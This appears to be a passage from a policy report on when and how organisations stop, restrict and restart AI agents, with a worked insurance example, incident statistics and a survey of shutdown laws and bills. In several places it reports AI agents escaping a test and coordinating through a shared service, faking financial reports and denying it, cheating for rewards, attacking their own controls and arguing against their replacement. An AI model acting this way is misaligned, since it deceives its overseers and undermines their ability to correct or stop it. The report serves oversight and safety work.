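### Arranging the work so that nobody has to trust the component

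**Narrow permissions** limit what a component can do before anyone notices a problem. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for the service they turned into a message board. After the July outage, OpenAI stopped issuing that credential to new research work and restricted the requests that agents could make. An organisation can review each of an agent's permissions for what else it makes possible, particularly when many agents hold it. For example, an agent that can save a file in a shared place can also leave a message there.

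**Separate authority** keeps a component from approving its own work. Companies already have one employee approve an invoice and another pay it. Similarly, an agent that does a job should not be able to widen its own permissions, authorise other agents or restart itself after a stop. A message from another agent should not count as approval either. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help, but the software that manages permissions can enforce these limits even when a model makes a mistake.

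A component is most dangerous when it is indispensable and also supervises itself. Suppose a company's payment agent pays suppliers, checks the payments for errors and writes the daily report on them. If the agent goes wrong, its report may be wrong too, and if the company pauses it, the checks stop along with the payments. The company can give the checking to a separate program that reads the bank's records instead of the agent's and is managed by different staff. Running both on the same model would weaken this safeguard, since they might miss the same errors. If the checker breaks down, a person can approve each payment, so the company can keep paying suppliers without letting payments go unchecked.

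The company also needs to be able to stop the agent from outside the model, without its cooperation. Asking the agent to stop is still worthwhile, because a cooperative agent can finish a step or hand over its work. Staff should sign the request and cut off the agent's access if it hasn't stopped within a set time. They also have to cut off anything it has started. *Human Control* (2023), a formal study of shutdown, counts a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too, and treats the agent's decision to obey as separate from the shutdown.

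No single control will hold against agents that search for gaps in it. OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once. It also warns that agents may attack the controls themselves. OpenAI says its new controls took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research.

Somebody must also be willing to use the stop. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert on 27 June had counted as one of these, the on-call staff would have needed evidence that it was false to keep the test running. Agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes. During the July attack, they posted an average of nearly 300 messages and files in that time.

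## Deciding whether to stop, restrict or keep running

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts settles in advance what staff do when they can't tell whether an alert is true. Most decisions about a running system leave more open than that. Staff have to weigh a harm that may never happen against an outage that certainly will, often before anyone knows the cause. It helps to work through the same questions each time and write down the answers:

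1. What have staff observed, what do they only suspect, and how much of the evidence comes from the system itself?
2. What could go wrong, how soon, and could anyone undo it?
3. What would a stop cost, given the fallback as it is today?
4. Which restrictions would remove most of the danger, and what would they cost?
5. Who decides, and what happens if that person doesn't answer?
6. When will somebody review the decision, and what evidence would change it?

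A decision to keep a system running needs a review date as much as a decision to stop it does. Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue. If they had set a review date, somebody would at least have had to look again.

### When a stop is worth its cost

The simplest rule is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size, and to stop the system if the result is more than the cost of shutting it down. Suppose an insurer notices that its claims agent has twice opened medical records it had no reason to read. A leak of those records would cause £50 million of harm. Engineers need 72 hours to fix the fault, whether or not the agent keeps running, and each hour without the agent costs £40,000. Stopping it would therefore cost £2.88 million, so under this rule the insurer should stop the agent if the probability of a leak in those 72 hours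 is above 5.76%.

If the insurer has a fallback that carries 80% of the service, stopping costs only £576,000 and is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 1.15%. This lower threshold matters because staff can rarely estimate such a probability closely. If they put it between 2% and 10%, the rule clearly supports stopping when there is a fallback, but is inconclusive when there isn't.

The insurer could also restrict the agent by having a person approve every record it opens. Suppose this would remove 80% of the risk but halve the agent's speed, at a cost of £1.44 million over the 72 hours. The table shows the cost of each option plus the harm the insurer should still expect, in millions of pounds.

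| Probability of a leak | Keep running | Restrict | Stop, no fallback | Stop, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.58 |
| 3% | 1.50 | 1.74 | 2.88 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 2.50 | 1.94 | 2.88 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 2.44 | 2.88 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 10.00 | 3.44 | 2.88 | 0.58 |

Without a fallback, restricting the agent is the cheapest option between 3.6% and 14.4%. If there is a fallback, stopping the agent completely costs less than restricting it and prevents more. The insurer probably couldn't restrict the agent and run the fallback at the same time, because both would need the same people.

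The rule assumes that a stop prevents all of the harm. If it would prevent only half, because the agent may already have sent some records elsewhere, the threshold without a fallback doubles to 11.5%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that switching a system off works only if people notice the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. If an abrupt halt would corrupt the insurer's claims database, that damage belongs in the shutdown cost too.

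A short pause is often better than either running on or stopping for three days. If a leak is equally likely in each of the 72 hours, a total probability of 5.76% is 0.08% an hour. On a £50 million loss, that is an expected £40,000 an hour, which equals the cost of an hour's outage. So if a full stop is justified under the rule, pausing the agent while staff check the alert is too. At a total probability of 10%, two hours of checking with the agent running would mean an expected loss of about £139,000. Pausing the agent for those two hours would cost £80,000, and if the alert proved false, the insurer could restart it with no further loss. This works only if pausing the agent is safe.

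### Harm that nobody can undo

The rule treats a 1% chance of losing £50 million as equal to a certain loss of £500,000. That is reasonable for a firm that could absorb either loss and makes many such decisions, since good and bad luck will roughly cancel out. The rule is a poor guide if losing £50 million would bankrupt the firm. Even with its fallback, the insurer would let the agent run at a 1% risk of a leak. If it accepted that risk once a month for five years, it would have a 45% chance of at least one leak.

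When the possible harm is very large, the threshold also becomes too low for anyone to apply. If the harm would cost £5 billion, a stop costing £2.88 million is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above about one in 1,700. The decision therefore depends on whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, which staff can't tell from two odd entries in a log. When the harm is people's deaths, the insurer's customers and its accountants may also disagree about what monetary value to give it.

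When a harm can't be undone, it makes more sense to stop or isolate the system unless somebody can show that the harm is very unlikely. An organisation can restart a stopped agent, but it can't recall leaked records or reverse a death. OpenAI followed this principle when it restricted work on Astra in August without waiting for proof of the danger.

Taken too far, though, this principle would require stopping every system. A one-in-a-million chance of £5 trillion of harm counts as £5 million under the simple rule, which is more than the insurer's outage would cost, and anyone can imagine a disaster of that size. Thorstad argues that the existing arguments for an existential catastrophe from AI systems nobody can shut down need substantial further assumptions and evidence. An organisation can ask specifically how its system could cause such harm with the access it actually has. Unlike an agent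 that sorts insurance claims, one that controls chlorine tanks has an obvious way to cause a mass poisoning.

Nobody has settled what should trigger a shutdown in the most extreme cases. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, discusses an off switch that could halt dangerous AI nationally or internationally. It lists when to use the switch and who should control it among the questions that still need research.

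### Choosing the limit in advance

Staff can't observe a probability, so an organisation has to define its limits as events they can see. The insurer might decide to remove the agent's access to medical records after one unexplained opening of a record, and to stop the agent altogether after three in a day. Setting these limits beforehand also lets people decide without the pressure of losing £40,000 an hour. But a limit may not suit a particular case, so somebody needs the power to stop the agent before it reaches the limit.

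Pilots mostly ignore limits of this kind. Under airline policies, crews should abandon a landing and climb away (a "go-around") if the approach is unstable. About 4% of approaches are unstable, but crews go around in only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Most of the other unstable approaches presumably end in safe landings, which may persuade crews that the limit is too strict. Perez notes that the industry has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

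An alarm also depends on people understanding it. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, pressure alarms sounded in the control room, but the operators blamed liquid collecting in the vent pipes, a familiar problem. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

A limit that stops the system automatically avoids both problems. It suits cases where the measurement is reliable and a sudden halt is safe, as with shutdown systems in chemical plants. Where a halt would be dangerous, reaching the limit can instead trigger a restriction and alert a person.

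Limits on single actions will miss an agent that drifts away from its task one reasonable-looking step at a time, so the organisation also has to track totals, such as the number of records an agent opens in a week. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations by drifting agents, an average of nearly four steps before they happened. That would give staff time to restrict an agent if they check its actions in real time.

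### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In publicly reported incidents, people seldom stop an AI system that is causing harm. Perez's study, mentioned earlier, uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 and set 80 aside to develop his rules for classifying them. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the other 1,400 from the same reports. He removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

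| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nobody stopped the system | 972 |
| A private organisation, such as the developer, withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cut it off | 34 |
| A technical control built into the system stopped it | 32 |

Built-in controls accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops (13%), and institutions carried out the other 209. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016 because it was posting racist messages.

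In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126. No incident was coded as impossible to stop.

The 340 cases are the most relevant to an organisation deciding whether to stop, but they are also among the least certain. It is debatable whether a stop was available when an operator could have switched off its own system but nobody had the authority to make it do so. The two models disagreed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 cases. Where no other rule settled it, Perez counted the stop as available, so the true number may be lower than 340. The study also doesn't establish why people left those stops unused.

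| Judgement | Cases in which the models agreed | Agreement adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI was central to the harm | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system, if anything | 80% | 0.46 |
| Whether a stop was feasible | 60% | 0.32 |

In the right-hand column, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These scores come out lower when most cases have the same answer, as they do here. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed five. The main result still seems to hold, since 82.6% of the 677 incidents that the models coded identically throughout had no stop.

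The finding that authority was usually the missing element is weaker, because Perez's rules automatically counted fake images and other AI-generated content spread on platforms as a legal gap, and such cases are common in the database. Where a stop was possible but absent, the technology was missing in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm and 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems. These groups are small, and the models were less reliable at judging how autonomous a system was. Chatbots account for 18 of the 51 physical cases, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice, so the result isn't only about vehicles and robots. Still, an organisation that runs agents has reason to check that it can stop them before spending much time on who may do so.

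Two of the 1,213 incidents involve resistance to being stopped, but neither is clear evidence of a system trying to stay switched on. In 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political subject in unrelated answers, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed.

Some harms, such as a fatal crash, are over before anyone can react, and Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. The 80% is therefore not the rate at which organisations fail to stop their systems. This distinction is hard to apply. He counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian as a stop, but not a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol days after one hit a child.

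The database relies on public reports, so it also misses successful stops that haven't been disclosed. Anthropic undid part of the training of Mythos Preview in February 2026, after finding that the model was earning rewards by cheating, but did not disclose this until August.

### Why organisations wait

Stopping the system costs the organisation money immediately, while much of the harm from keeping it running may fall on other people. Suppose the insurer would pay only £10 million of the £50 million harm from a leak, and its customers would bear the rest. If it has no fallback and considers only its own losses, it won't stop the system until the probability of a leak reaches 28.8%, five times the threshold it would use if it counted everyone's losses. The person deciding should therefore have an estimate of the total harm, including harm to others, and should not be the manager whose targets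 the outage would hurt.

Even inside one company, the person who sees a hazard may have no power to act on it, and the manager who has the power may not understand the evidence. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. An organisation could divide authority over an AI agent in the same way. If an analyst recommended stopping the agent, a named duty manager would answer yes or no within 15 minutes and give reasons. If no answer came, the analyst could restrict the agent until somebody decided.

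Many limits also leave the judgement to the people who want the system to keep running. If a policy tells the product team to stop the agent when an error is "serious", the team can decide each time that the error isn't serious. A limit on the number of wrong payments gives the team less discretion, particularly if somebody outside the team counts them. The person watching the system also has to stay alert. Research that Perez reviews found that people tend to defer to automated systems even when the systems are wrong, and lose concentration when they rarely have to act.

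The evidence for this decision may also come from the system itself. In one experiment cited by Perez, AI agents doing financial work under threat of dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when asked. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that, once AI systems do much of the company's research, they may also do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. It calls for very high standards of evidence in that case. Perez replies that a high standard doesn't help much against a system able to hide the evidence.

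An AI system might also argue for its own survival in ways that sound like good advice. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a test that a model fails if it argues against replacing an AI system by citing, for example, the risks of the transition, the money already spent or the loss of institutional memory. The existence of this test does not show how common the behaviour is in use.

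Such objections can also be true. Transition risk and lost knowledge are real drawbacks of a shutdown, and managers who ignored them because an AI system raised them could make a bad decision. The insurer should check them against evidence the agent doesn't control, such as the results of its last fallback drill. If the agent predicts that claims processing would fall to 30% of normal but staff managed 80% in the drill, the insurer should use the drill figure.

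### Stopping too readily

Needless stops also harm people. An insurer that stops its agent at every alarm leaves sick customers waiting for their money. Even a go-around, in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away, has risks, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* cautions that airlines need to understand those risks before they encourage crews to go around more often.

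How many false alarms an organisation should accept depends on how much it could lose by ignoring a real one. Suppose that, in 1,000 days, the insurer's alarm goes off on five days when the agent has a serious fault and on 20 when it doesn't. If every serious fault would lead to a leak costing £50 million unless the agent was stopped, ignoring an alarm would carry a 20% chance of a leak. The insurer should therefore stop the agent every time, even though four stops in five will turn out to be needless.

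If only one serious fault in ten would lead to a leak, each alarm has a 2% chance of leading to one. Without a fallback, stopping for 72 hours at all 25 alarms would cost £72 million to prevent an expected £25 million of harm. Pausing for two hours each time would cost £2 million. If two hours is long enough to identify most of the false alarms, the insurer can limit longer stops to the remaining alarms.

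A stop can also be too broad. After the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and replaced it with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an article that estimates about 60,000 jobs were lost, although some of those would probably have been lost because of the disaster anyway.

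An organisation that halts all its AI agents because one misbehaved may be making the same mistake. But if the others run on the same model with the same permissions, they may well share the fault, as OpenAI had to assume about the models closely related to its research model. Staff can first stop every agent that shares the suspected cause, then restart each one once they know it isn't affected.

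Sometimes a restriction is enough. When the US road-safety regulator was concerned about Tesla's Autosteer in 2023, the resulting recall of two million cars was a software update that added driver alerts and limited the feature's use, so the cars stayed on the road. That same year, California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless taxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Unlike cars using Autosteer, these taxis had no driver on board who could take over.

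Organisations tend to learn more from failing to stop a system when they should have than from stopping one needlessly, because the failure ends in visible harm. After a stop, nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. Recording the losses and disruption from every stop, along with what investigators later found, would help an organisation decide whether to tighten or loosen its limits. It should not punish staff who stopped a system in good faith, or they will wait longer next time.

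### Starting again

Restarting a system calls for more evidence than stopping it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order 20 months later, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly, including new software. Pilots also needed new training.

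The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, and let each aircraft fly again once its operator had modified the battery by an approved method. Neither grounding order set a return date, which would have put pressure on everyone to finish on time whether or not the aircraft were safe. Airlines had to show that they had dealt with the danger, but they did not have to wait for the accident investigators to finish.

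Before restarting an AI system, the people responsible should show that they can reproduce the fault in a test and that the fix prevents it, or that they have removed the access that made the harm possible. They should also show that nothing left over from the stopped system, such as queued work or old passwords, will become active again. Somebody who didn't build the fix should check all this. The US government did this check for Fable 5 in June 2026, when Anthropic had an obvious interest in bringing it back quickly. OpenAI's pause in September ends when OpenAI itself is confident in its safeguards, which gives outsiders less reason to trust the result.

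The insurer could return its claims agent to work in stages:

1. The agent runs on a copy of the data, including the claims that led it to the medical records.
2. It works alongside the fallback on real claims, but nobody acts on its answers.
3. It handles a small share of claims, with a person approving each action.
4. It takes on more claims and gets its permissions back one at a time, while the fallback staff stay available.

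Each stage needs a limit that returns the agent to the previous stage if crossed, and enough cases to judge the agent's error rate. If an agent makes no errors in a run of cases, staff can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below three divided by the number of cases. To show that the agent opens an unnecessary record in fewer than one claim in 1,000, the insurer needs about 3,000 claims in a row without an error, which takes six days at 500 claims a day.

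The time this takes adds to the cost of a shutdown, so it is worth preparing the tests in advance. If the insurer could fix and check the agent in 24 hours instead of 72, a stop without a fallback would cost £960,000 and would be worthwhile at any probability above 1.92%.

Testing can't rule out every fault, however. To show that a fault occurs in fewer than one claim in a million, the insurer would need three million claims without an error, and an agent that recognised the tests might behave better in them than on real claims. For a rare but very harmful fault, limiting what the agent can reach is safer. The insurer could give it a short summary of each claim and keep the medical records on a system the agent can't access.

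## What the law requires and what legislators propose

The insurer has so far decided for itself whether to stop its faulty claims agent. A law could require the agent to have a stop control, let a public authority order the insurer to stop it, or oblige the insurer to keep paying claims while the agent is off. As of December 2026, laws written for AI only partly cover the first two and hardly address the third. The strictest duties to keep a service running come from rules for financial firms, which apply to all kinds of software.

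Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Most of these apply to a service or its use, not to the running system. The Californian law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling, but the system keeps running for everyone else. None of the forty fully sets out how companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The survey leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving, so it doesn't count the financial rules.

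### Who must be able to stop a system

The AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but they apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems built into regulated products and systems for uses that the Act lists, such as scoring loan applicants.

- **Article 14(4)(e)** requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state.
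- **Article 20** requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
- **Article 26(5)** requires the deployer to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if there is reason to think it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor, and the authorities.

No company has to obey these three articles yet. Shelby describes a postponement to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products. The change was provisional when he wrote, but The National Law Review reported that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Act therefore does not require a lender's credit-scoring model to have a stop button until December 2027. It would probably never require one for an agent that pays a company's suppliers, because paying invoices is not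 a listed use.

The duties will leave gaps even when they apply. The Act does not define a safe state, so it is unclear whether an agent that halts with 90 payments pending at the bank has reached one. The deployer has to judge the risk against the provider's instructions, usually without being able to inspect the model.

The duties may also fall on a company that cannot halt the model. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider under the Act. The original provider, which may still run the model, must then give the new provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act, but Perez found no duty to help it stop the model. A new provider that runs the program acting on the model's output can halt that program itself, so it needs this help less. But halting one program does not stop other products from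 using the same model, so the help matters more if the fault is in the model.

The United States has no federal law that requires AI companies to be able to stop their systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, has a voluntary framework. Item MANAGE 2.4 of the framework recommends having mechanisms "in place and applied" to override, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use.

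The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also leave this gap. They commit the companies to delay or withhold a model in some circumstances, but not to build a way to stop one already in use. The companies may well have one anyway, since Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June.

Deployers seem less well prepared. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks. It found that 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Their organisations could still cancel a subscription, but that may be too slow if an agent is sending out customers' data.

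### Who may order a stop

No public authority in the EU may press the stop button that Article 14 requires, or order anyone to press it. Several authorities, in the EU and elsewhere, have other powers:

| Authority | When it may act | What it may require |
|---|---|---|
| National regulators in the EU | A system presents a risk and breaches the AI Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall, within 15 working days at most |
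| European Commission | It considers a measure against a general-purpose model necessary | Restricted availability, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Any central government agency in South Korea | People's lives or bodies are in imminent danger | Emergency shutdown, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse |
| State agencies in Vietnam | A serious incident has occurred | Temporary suspension, recall or reassessment |
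| Chinese regulators | A provider refuses to correct a breach, or the circumstances are serious | Suspension or an end to the service |

The EU has the powers of a product regulator. A recall under the AI Act can include disabling a system that customers already use. But a deadline of 15 working days suits a defective product better than an agent that is breaking into another company's computers.

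Of these powers, the Commission's most directly affects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because it covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The Commission can use this power to take a model off the European market, but the article sets out no emergency procedure for stopping what the model is doing.

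South Korea comes closest to having an emergency stop in law. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central agency can ask a developer or provider to activate an emergency shutdown. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown where no such function exists. The law also does not specify which agency should act. South Korea's newer AI law, which took effect in January 2026, more than five years after agencies gained this power, funds research into how an emergency shutdown might work.

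Vietnam's AI law has applied since March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, deployers must record and report what happened, and state agencies can step in when necessary. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services contain the only rule on preserving evidence, and it is partial. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and store the relevant records.

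The US government had no such law to use when it acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, a kind of order that normally governs which foreigners may receive American technology. The directive cited national security authorities, but the government has not published it or stated its exact legal basis. An executive order on AI signed a week earlier could not have provided that basis, because it set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

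Export controls are an awkward way to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A provider with that ability would have kept the models running for Americans, even if the models endangered them. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

American states mostly require reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, as does New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53 and to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services under the RAISE Act. Neither law gives either office the power to halt the model.

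### Who must keep the service running

Under the AI Act, companies "may" use backup or fail-safe plans to make high-risk systems robust, but they don't have to. Financial firms have stricter duties because regulators worry about how others are affected when a bank stops operating.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. As Shelby points out, any AI system that supports a financial service counts as information technology under DORA, so the same rules cover it. A firm must have continuity plans and test them at least once a year. It also needs an exit strategy for each outside service that supports a critical or important function, so that it can leave the supplier without disrupting its business. Before signing a contract for such a service, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to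 replace and whether it already buys too much from that supplier or closely connected ones.

In Britain, financial firms have had to show since 2025 that they can stay within their impact tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. This applies whatever the cause of the disruption, so a bank whose payments depend on one AI model needs a way to cope with losing it. But firms set their own tolerances and list for themselves what each service relies on. A bank that leaves the model off its list won't test for its loss, and supervisors may not notice.

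These rules bind the firms that use AI. They affect suppliers of AI models mainly through contracts, because a bank has to obtain terms that let it meet its own duties. The EU and Britain can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector and then oversee it directly.

| Rules | Who must comply | How they reach a seller of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, on continuity and exit | Financial firms in the EU | Through customers' contracts |
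| DORA, on critical suppliers | Suppliers that EU authorities designate | Directly, after designation |
| UK operational resilience | Financial firms in Britain | Through customers' contracts |
| UK critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Directly, after designation |
| EU algorithmic trading | Firms that trade by algorithm | Through customers' contracts |

EU authorities named 19 companies in their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Shelby wrote in July 2026 that commentators expected the British Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers. Even direct oversight doesn't oblige a provider to keep an unsafe model running, so customers still need their own fallbacks.

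The EU's rules on algorithmic trading cover both stopping and continuity. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, and its supplementary rules require a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at every trading venue immediately. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. It also needs a continuity plan, tested every year, that includes another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions. It must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market.

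All of this would have helped Knight Capital in 2012. But similar rules would be harder to write for AI agents in general, because a trading algorithm sends its orders to a limited number of venues that accept cancellations, whereas an agent may send emails, change records and place orders with dozens of companies that don't accept them. The basic requirement to be able to stop a system, and to plan for what it leaves unfinished, would still apply.

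### Proposals for a legal off switch

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training, and every version of it under their control. Developers would have had to state beforehand when they would use this power and take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

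Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch on 18 September 2026, when he ordered a panel of experts to consider one for advanced systems and to draft a guide to AI safety, according to The Indian Express (2026). The order does not itself require any company to have a kill switch.

The most developed U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model producing output, end all users' access, suspend particular users or kinds of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

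The bill would also let the government order a stop:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders a proportionate response, which could be anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating data, warns the users affected as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
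4. The department checks compliance, for example by inspecting the company's site.
5. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and may go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request to the Secretary does not suspend the order, and it fails automatically if the Secretary hasn't decided within five days.

Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. Perez notes that, of the proposals he examined, only this bill requires a company to preserve the weights and operating data. But an order would have no time limit, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting the system. It also wouldn't apply to the companies that supply a provider's computing power.

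A covered incident could be sabotage of a lawful shutdown, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, or a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage would also count. All of these would count only if they happened outside structured testing.

That exception matters because the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and the withdrawal of Fable 5. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a structured test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A court might decide that the test ended when the agents broke out, but the bill's wording leaves this open. The bill does not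 clearly cover the Fable 5 case either. Researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards, but there is no sign that it had resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. The government might therefore have needed its export law even with the bill in force.

In late November the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it does not pass by then, he will have more influence in the next Congress, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. But President Trump remains in office, and Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided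 government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan proposal from September, would have NIST write standards and guidance for controlling AI agents, according to ITPro. It would do more for deployers than the Kill Switch Act, which covers only the largest providers, but guidance alone wouldn't compel anyone to act. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. On 16 September, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name, which would also make it easier to shut AI systems down, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

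### The case for a mandatory switch, and the objections

Supporters argue that companies shouldn't be free to decide whether their most powerful systems have an off switch. Lieu also wants the government to have clear authority, so that it doesn't have to "awkwardly use an export law" again. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, wants the government to be able to act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, since it allows an order only after a covered incident, but that incident could be a system evading a monitor, even if nobody was harmed.

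Some supporters expect an off switch to help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to the brakes that let a car go fast, and predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, told ITPro that customers could then rely on controls they can check instead of vendors' claims. For that, outsiders would need to be able to test the switch. The Kill Switch Act provides for inspections after an order, but not for regular drills.

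The Kill Switch Act requires each company to stop only its own system, as Anthropic did in June. Critics doubt that a kill switch is technically possible, but their objections apply to a switch for all AI. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke told IT Brew that a universal AI switch would be like trying to shut down the internet globally. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, told ITPro that AI also runs on phones, laptops and private networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before switching it off.

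The argument is strongest for copies that the provider does not control. Once a company has published a model's weights, no order to the company can recall the copies people have downloaded, and the same is true of stolen weights. SB 1047 reflected this limit by covering only versions under the developer's control. Some researchers have proposed chips that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. This could stop a copy that nobody has found, provided it runs on the new chips. But The Indian Express reports that changing chip designs could take years, and whoever renewed the authorisations would have great power over everyone's computing.

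Another objection is that such a power could be abused. A hacker who took over a kill switch could cut off every customer at once, and a government could misuse it too. The Kill Switch Act would count a system pursuing an unintended goal as a loss of control, so an official who wanted to punish a company might describe an ordinary malfunction that way. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic makes this worry plausible. The bill requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal to the courts, but a shutdown could hurt the company and its customers long before a court ruled. Perez would also require each order to give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows that it is still necessary.

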